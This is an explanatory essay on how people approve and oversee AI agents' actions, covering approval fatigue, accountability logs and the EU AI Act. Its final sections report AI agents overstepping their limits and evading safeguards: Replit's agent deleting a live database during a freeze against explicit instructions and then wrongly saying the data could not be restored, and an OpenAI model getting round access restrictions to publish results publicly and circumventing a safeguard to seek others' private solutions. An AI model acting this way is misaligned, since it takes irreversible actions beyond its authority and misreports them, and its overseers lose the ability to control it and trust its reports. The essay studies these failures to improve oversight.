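| Reads every prompt | 95 | 5 |
| Reads every second prompt and accepts the rest | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| Accepts everything unread | 100 | 0 |

If 5% of prompts deserve a "no", a perfectly careful user will approve 95% of them and a completely careless one will approve them all. Without knowing how many prompts deserved a "no", nobody can tell from an acceptance rate of 95% or 97% how closely people were reading. The rate can also change when attention doesn't. If users switch on automatic approval for harmless actions, the remaining prompts are riskier, and a user who reads as carefully as before will reject a larger share of them.

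The acceptance rate determines how many prompts people review for each one they reject. At 95%, they review 20 prompts per rejection. If each prompt takes five seconds, that adds up to 100 seconds, which is easy to justify if the rejected action would have deleted a customer database but hard to justify if it would have created a badly named file.

A company could test attention separately by occasionally inserting a harmless prompt that any attentive reader would reject, such as an order for 1,200 seals from a plant that always buys twelve, and counting how many people reject it. It would have to tell its staff about these tests and make sure that no approved test order reaches a supplier. A cruder check would be to compare the time people spend on a prompt with its length, since someone who approves a 300-word request in one second hasn't read it.

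#### Fewer and larger decisions

Anthropic addresses the problem partly by letting users set rules for each type of action. For example, a user can always allow Claude to read their calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Plan Mode replaces many small approvals with one decision about the whole plan. According to the company, users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

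Another way to reduce prompts is to reserve them for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, e.g. sending an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns and that each user message sets off around ten actions. If every action needed approval, the user would face some 40 prompts per session. If only irreversible actions did, they would face one in about every three sessions, assuming the 0.8% rate applied there too. I would expect people to read a prompt that appears so rarely. But software has to recognise the irreversible actions first, and Anthropic used a model to make that judgement in its sample of tool calls.

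In its autonomy study, Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, since it sells agents that are more useful when they run without interruption. The arithmetic above supports the advice for long series of harmless steps, but not for a single large payment.

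### One person with several agents

When one person runs several agents, the agents' requests compete for that person's attention. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is to run several agents at once among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Johnston and some co-authors work at OpenAI. The researchers counted two agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and recorded the highest number of concurrent agents each user ran in the week before 11 June 2026.

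About 64% of people with individual accounts and 67% with business accounts never had two agents running at once. Among OpenAI's own employees, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point in the week. The 1% of employees who used agents most logged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI isn't typical, since its staff know the models well and face no limits on their use.

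These figures count how many agents are running, not how many questions are waiting for an answer. Five agents may finish without asking anything, while one can interrupt its user every few minutes. The study therefore shows that some people, mainly the heaviest users, run several agents whose requests could compete, but it doesn't show how people deal with competing requests.

Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon and two colleagues studied Anthropic's workforce using internal records, surveys and 17 interviews, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. In August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees did. Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026) reports that in an internal survey in April, 20% of staff said their work had changed from doing tasks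 to "managing Claudes". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that setting up, directing and supervising agents made up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another engineer, or perhaps the same one, compared the job to looking after several children whose worries all demand equal attention. If every request looks equally pressing, the person has to open each one to find out whether it concerns a file name or a payment. Wang and colleagues note that employees have built tools to sort the requests.

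#### What the agents were waiting for

The study also found that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Business Today attributes this to agents often pausing for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals. Diario TI describes it as waiting for new instructions, which could also mean that an agent has finished its task and has nothing else to do. That kind of waiting does almost no harm, but an agent that has asked for the delivery date and can't continue without an answer may be holding up a repair.

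The 80% therefore doesn't measure unanswered questions, and reducing it isn't necessarily a good aim. People would have to check their agents constantly to keep them always busy. A useful measure would separate the time after a finished result from the time after a question or an approval request. Software that records task states, as A2A does, already has this information.

In an earlier internal study, most of Anthropic's employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work to Claude. They supervised and checked the rest, especially where the stakes were high. Both studies describe people who build the product and use it all day. A maintenance manager who looks at the purchasing agent twice a week will have fewer requests to sort but less practice judging them.

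### When the agent has a favourite

In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model list the important decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This looks like a sensible division of labour, with people choosing the goal and the agent working out the details, but the records don't show how freely each decision was made.

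An experiment with human participants casts doubt on how independent such choices are. Anthropic had 50 professional analysts carry out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes how Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin designed it:

1. Each analyst had to advise whether a fictional farming programme should expand or stop.
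2. On the way, they faced four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each had two defensible options.
3. For each decision, the researchers chose one option at random and instructed the agent to favour it. The analysts didn't know this.
4. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

Because chance determined the agent's favourite, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time, whatever their own views. They agreed with it in 86% of decisions. As a rough model, suppose that in a share *f* of decisions the agent's view settled the matter, and that in the rest it had no effect. Then

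*f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86

which gives *f* = 0.72. On this reading, the agent's random preference decided nearly three quarters of the choices.

Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. An interface that asks people for their view before showing the agent's recommendation may therefore help less than designers hope.

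When the analysts explained their decisions afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Asking people whether an agent influenced them is evidently a poor way to find out. A model given the transcript might do no better, because it could attribute the decision to the analyst who typed "use yield per hectare".

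#### How far the result reaches

Analysts in this experiment could reasonably follow the agent, since both options were defensible and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. The worry is that the agents argued for an option picked at random and would have argued just as readily for the other. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* lists two limits that Anthropic acknowledges: the experiment covered one task, and the researchers had deliberately configured the agents to take sides. An agent with a mild preference might persuade fewer people.

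The agent's preference had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent had favoured calculating the results for all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme to all farms, compared with 36% otherwise. With 50 analysts in total, chance could produce a difference of that size. The researchers' explanation is that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and a threshold set in advance, which would make sense because a number leaves less room for persuasion than a choice of method.

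Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one. Six of the 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50. The analysts without an agent had picked their own group and had less experience on average, so these differences don't prove that the agent made the work faster or better. Still, an agent can help people while also steering them.

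The experiment matters for hand-off points because Claude Code stops most often to offer a choice between approaches. A message with two options and a recommendation is tagged "question", and the person does decide. If the purchasing agent writes "I suggest the 600-euro seals, three weeks should be fine", many managers will probably agree, and this will be recorded as their choice. Asking "By what date do the pumps need the seals?" gives the agent less influence, since the manager knows the repair schedule and the agent has no argument to offer about it. Where possible, an agent should therefore ask for the facts that a choice depends on before asking the person to choose.

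The researchers varied what the agent argued for, but they didn't compare questions with and without a recommendation, or with and without a label. Having half the agents list both options neutrally would show how much of the 86% comes from the agent's advocacy and how much from people's habit of accepting the apparent default.

### A displayed mode can go unnoticed

A mode tag helps only if people notice it. Even airline pilots, who have years of training and a panel in front of them showing the autopilot's active modes, can miss a mode change. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots' use of cockpit automation in the 1990s, found that pilots lost track of the mode they were in, particularly when the automation changed mode by itself, for instance on reaching a set altitude. Pilots who press a button expect a change and look for it, but they have no such prompt to look when the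 automation makes the change.

Software for agents has similar unannounced changes, such as when Linear's issue tracker stops showing a session as awaiting input, or when a colleague lets the purchasing agent place orders. The screen shows the correct state, but the manager still assumes the old one. Announcing the change is therefore safer than only displaying the new state, especially when the agent gains the power to spend money. A person with five agents has five modes to remember and checks each agent far less often than a pilot checks the instruments.

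A pilot may have only seconds to notice a wrong mode, while a manager often has hours, and an order confirmation will eventually reveal what happened. This makes the mistake easier for a manager to catch, but a manager can also leave for the afternoon to do other work, which makes it harder. The cockpit studies therefore can't predict how often managers will miss a mode tag, but they are a reason to test the tags on the people who will use them.

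Such a test would have to keep everything but the label the same. Participants could play the maintenance manager, read in the repair schedule that the pumps need the seals within a week, and then receive the message "Twelve seals, 600 euros, delivery in three weeks". Half would see only the message, while the rest would also see the tag "approval request" and the line "assumed: three weeks is soon enough". The researchers would count how many people in each group correct the date before the order goes out. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%, they would need about 93 people in each group.

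Asking participants afterwards whether the agent had already spent the money would make the result more useful, because it would separate those who overlooked the tag from those who saw it and did nothing. Each participant should also first handle several dozen correctly tagged messages in which every assumption is harmless, because a manager's inbox would look like that after a month. Anthropic's session data can't replace this experiment, since they compare users and tasks, not labels.

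## Accountability: what hand-offs record, and what cases and law show

Suppose the twelve seals arrive on 30 October, eleven days after the pumps failed, and the plant's director wants to know how that happened. *Accountability* means being able to establish who decided what, on what information and with what authority, and to make that person or body explain the decision, repair the damage or accept a penalty.

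A log provides only part of accountability. It may show that somebody approved an order at 16:40, but not whether the approver knew the delivery date was a guess. It doesn't make anyone explain their decisions, and a company can keep complete logs that nobody reads. The owner of a small workshop who makes every purchase personally is accountable without any log. Logs become necessary when an agent, several employees and a supplier's software all contribute to one order, because nobody remembers the whole sequence.

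### What a hand-off can leave behind

To reconstruct a hand-off, an investigator needs the agent's exact question, the options and any recommendation that came with it, the name of the person who answered, and whatever that person changed and why. CHAP can store all of this in an append-only evidence log, where new entries never replace old ones. Shahid and colleagues want CHAP's server to save each entry together with the change it causes, so that an order can't become "approved" without leaving a record. If someone reverses a piece of work, the log gains a corrective entry.

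Stricter setups add a *hash* to each entry, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. People and agents can also sign their messages with private keys, so the server's operator can't invent an approval in somebody else's name. The simplest setup has neither feature, so everyone has to trust the log's operator. That is a problem if the operator also built the agent and would rather the customer were found at fault.

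Signatures also help show which version a person approved. In an invented example from Shahid and colleagues, the new head of marketing at an advertising agency's client insists that the company never approved a tagline. A signed approval that includes a fingerprint of the final text identifies the exact version and the previous head of marketing, who approved it.

CHAP records a person's changes to an agent's work as a *structured override*. Suppose the purchasing agent drafts the 900-euro order and the head of purchasing changes it to the 600-euro seals. The override contains the original draft, the exact change, the final version, her name, her reason and the company rules she applied. An optional field records whether she kept the agent's underlying decision. She would have kept it if she had only corrected the delivery address, but by switching suppliers she replaced it with her own.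 This difference matters when something goes wrong, such as a late delivery, because the agent's draft order would have had the seals at the plant in four days.

The log can't mark a guess that the agent doesn't flag. It stores the message that the software sent, which may be more than the manager saw if a phone cut it off after two lines. Permanent storage can also conflict with people's right to have their personal data erased. Shahid and colleagues advise companies to keep sensitive content elsewhere and put only a reference in the log, but they list the conflict with erasure as unfinished work.

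### The late seals, with and without a record

Without such a log, the director might find only one line in the ordering system: "Twelve pump seals, 600 euros, approved by maintenance manager on 9 October at 16:40, delivered on 30 October." The director would naturally conclude that the manager chose the slow supplier. The manager might reply that nobody said the date was open, but with the agent's draft gone, neither of them could prove whether that was true.

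With a log, the director could see this sequence:

| Time on 9 October | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:05 | The manager assigns the order for twelve seals and gives no delivery date |
| 10:20 | The agent asks whether the pumps need the seals within a week or whether three weeks is soon enough. The deadline is 16:00 and the default answer is "three weeks" |
| 16:00 | The deadline passes without a reply, and the default takes effect |
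| 16:05 | The agent requests approval for the 600-euro order. The draft gives the delivery time as three weeks and doesn't mention the unanswered question |
| 16:40 | The manager approves the draft without changes |
| 16:41 | The agent places the order |

The three-week figure came from a default, and nobody had decided that it was soon enough. The draft presented it as an ordinary delivery term. The manager bears some responsibility, since they knew the repair schedule and could have noticed the problem, but whoever chose a default that commits the plant to the slow supplier bears more.

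The full sequence in the log also suggests a different fix: changing the default to a reservation and showing unanswered questions on the approval form. The director would probably have told the manager to be more careful if the single line had been the only evidence.

The log doesn't show whether the manager saw the question at 10:20, and it can be used to find who chose the default answer only if the company also records changes to the agent's settings. Shahid and colleagues list eight sets of questions that a company using CHAP should be able to answer, such as who delegated a task, which version of the agent did the work and whether an outsider can check that nobody has altered the log. The list doesn't include who chose a default answer, which is the most important fact in this case.

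### Abstentions and timeouts

Now suppose that no order went out. If the agent said it had no authority to buy from an unlisted supplier, the head of purchasing had a decision to make and may have to answer for the delay. If the agent's server crashed, somebody has to restart it, but nobody has neglected a decision. The status "no order placed" fits both situations. A manager who mistakes the abstention for a crash will restart the agent, which will stop at the same rule, and the one person who could make an exception won't be told.

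CHAP's categories of abstention help to find the right person. For the seals, insufficient evidence would lead to the manager who knows the date, conflicting policies to the people who wrote the purchasing rules, and a limit of authority to the head of purchasing.

The same distinction applies to people. If the head of purchasing abstains because her brother owns the supplier, she has made a decision that she can explain, and the request should go to her deputy. If she never opened the request, software that records her silence as an approval or a refusal is recording a decision she didn't make. In sample code by Shahid and colleagues, an agent that has asked the personnel department about a leave policy saves the reply as policy only if its status is "answered", so a default that applied because everyone was busy doesn't become a company rule.

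Mixing up abstentions and crashes also distorts statistics. An agent that abstains on two orders in 100 and crashes on eight would appear to decline 10% of its work. A company that promotes agents partly on their abstention rate, as in CHAP's sample rule, could mistake an unreliable agent for a cautious one.

### The moral crumple zone

A record that names the approver can make it easier to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on someone who had little control over the automated system that failed. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

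One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct display of the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. News coverage still focused on human error. A presidential commission wrote that only human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident, although its report also described systemic problems at the plant.

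Approval requests from agents can put people in the same position. The manager in the example had a form that said "delivery in three weeks", no sign that this was a default, and perhaps 40 other requests to deal with. The approval is still in the manager's name. Adding an approval step takes little work for the developer, because the user does the extra work, and it gives the developer evidence that a human agreed. Developers who worry about complaints therefore have a reason to add approvals even where these catch few errors, and approval fatigue makes each additional one less useful.

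A better log can strengthen the case against the wrong person, because a signature shows beyond reasonable doubt whose key approved the order but does not show how much the key's owner understood. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not protect against a human who approves without reading.

An example from Shahid and colleagues also shows how blame can enter a log as if it were data. A junior lawyer reviews a contract with an AI assistant and approves a limit on liability that the firm doesn't allow for this important client. A partner corrects the clause and tags the change "junior-escalation-miss". Shahid and colleagues suggest that the firm count these tags each quarter to guide its training. They don't discuss why the assistant failed to tell the junior that the client had special terms. A firm that only counts the tags will conclude that its juniors need more training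 and may never examine the software.

### When an approval is a real decision

Dropping the approval request wouldn't solve this problem, because the manager would have even less control. It would be better to treat an approval as the person's own decision only under certain conditions.

| Condition | Test for the seals | What a record could show |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Did the form say that nobody had confirmed the date? | The form as displayed, with its assumptions |
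| Time | Could the manager check the repair schedule first? | When they opened the request and replied, and how many others were waiting |
| Competence | Does the approver know when the pumps need the seals? | Their role and training |
| Authority | May the approver choose the dearer supplier? | Their spending limit on that day |
| An effective refusal | Would "no" have stopped the order and left a workable alternative? | What the software did after earlier refusals |

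If one of these conditions fails, at least part of the responsibility belongs to whoever controlled it. The designer of the form is responsible for a hidden default. A company that gives its head of purchasing an hour to clear 120 requests, or 30 seconds each, shares responsibility for what she misses. But a manager who had a clear form, enough time and the power to refuse can't fairly blame the agent for an order they didn't read.

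Some of these conditions are easy to satisfy only formally. A company can hold a training session that teaches nothing, or give someone the authority to refuse and then complain whenever they use it. Past refusals are a more reliable check, since an investigator can see whether the agent stopped when somebody said no.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of these systems. Annex III of the Act covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

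The duties were due to apply generally from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that year, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

An agent that buys pump seals is probably not high-risk, but the duties probably would apply if the plant used an agent to rank applicants for a fitter's job. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the classification depends on a system's purpose and actual use, so calling a system "just a chatbot" does not exempt it.

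#### Logs, oversight and the people in charge

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't expressly require the log to name whoever approved an action.

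The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

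The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which covers much of the table above. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, and tell workers before using one in their workplace. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have no record of a decision if a rejected applicant complains two months later.

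Companies may find it easier to appoint a supervisor than to provide real supervision. According to IAPP, teams that must document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who holds a post, but not whether that person had time to read the requests.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on the providers who develop systems and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can use the manual to warn users about the bias, but the deployer may still ask each user to make hundreds of decisions a day. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter criticises people who treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is overseeing the system.

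#### What the Act leaves open about questions

All three articles cover what people can do to a system or learn from it, but none states when an agent must stop by itself and ask. Suppose a recruitment agent's instructions don't mention driving licences, but the agent assumes that fitters need one and ranks applicants accordingly. A supervisor could press a stop button, but would have no reason to without knowing about the assumption.

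Article 14 doesn't settle whether an agent must flag its assumptions or ask about them. A regulator could reasonably argue that the agent must, because the article covers interface design and the ability to detect anomalies, and nobody can effectively oversee an agent that hides its assumptions. The article also doesn't limit how many requests one person may handle, specify what should happen when nobody replies, or require logs to distinguish an abstention from a timeout.

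The plant's contracts and general liability law, not the three articles, determine who pays for a stopped filling line, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

### Agents that acted where a request was due

Published incidents can show what records exist after a failure and who is held responsible, but not how often agents skip a request they should have made, because nobody counts the times an agent asked and the work went on normally. Newspapers also prefer to report spectacular failures, and companies choose which of their own incidents to publish.

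#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build programs by describing them. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent should at least have sent an approval request.

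Much of the public record consisted of Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to him. Tom's Hardware quotes him asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent said yes, and explained in part that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because the question already contained most of the answer and a language model can produce a plausible motive for almost anything. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

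Later accounts differ even on the damage. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions permanent data loss, which contradicts Fortune's report. A log of the agent's actions, independent of its chat replies, would be a better source for the cause and extent of the damage.

Recovering from such an accident can also remove evidence. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback function reverts the conversation with the AI as well as the database. Unless Replit keeps a separate copy, a customer who restores yesterday's data may lose the conversation that shows what went wrong today. But under CHAP, a rollback would leave the earlier entries in place.

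Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failure unacceptable and, as NDTV reports, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and announced a planning mode. Separating the databases is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

The user didn't become a moral crumple zone here. One likely reason is that he hadn't approved the deletion, so there was no approval to hold against him. His large audience may also have helped. A less prominent customer who had accepted a vague request to "clean up the data" might have found it much harder to get a refund.

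#### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that worked on a public contest in training small language models efficiently. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, got round restrictions meant to block outside access, and published its result.

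The two instructions contradicted each other, so the model should have asked, "The contest requires a public submission, but you told me to use only Slack. Which applies?" It could also have followed the stricter instruction and reported the conflict. Earlier models tended to stop at such restrictions, and in this contest they gave up on the public submission.

The record is much better than in Lemkin's case, because OpenAI was monitoring the model and the submission was public. OpenAI could establish which instruction the model had followed and how long it took to find a way out, which was an hour. The company closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. No rollback could make the result private again, which is why an agent should ask for approval before publishing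 something, even when publishing costs nothing.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. The post doesn't name anyone responsible for the model's permissions or describe any outside review, so OpenAI controlled the evidence, the investigation and the published account. When it replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It concedes that replays don't reliably reproduce the original behaviour, so the test is evidence for the new safeguards but doesn't prove they would have prevented the publication.

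In another incident from the same post, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, it found a way around the safeguard and said so in its comments to the user. The comments left useful evidence, but the model wasn't asking for approval, because it carried on without waiting for a reply. A user who wasn't reading along could learn of the plan only after the model had acted on it.

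This incident also shows a limit to what a person's approvals can prove. OpenAI notes that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would approve. Someone who has approved ten harmless-looking steps hasn't necessarily agreed to that result. The company's new monitor therefore examines the whole sequence, and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. To make an informed decision, the user needs the alert to show where the steps are leading, since a request to approve the eleventh step would leave them no better informed than before.
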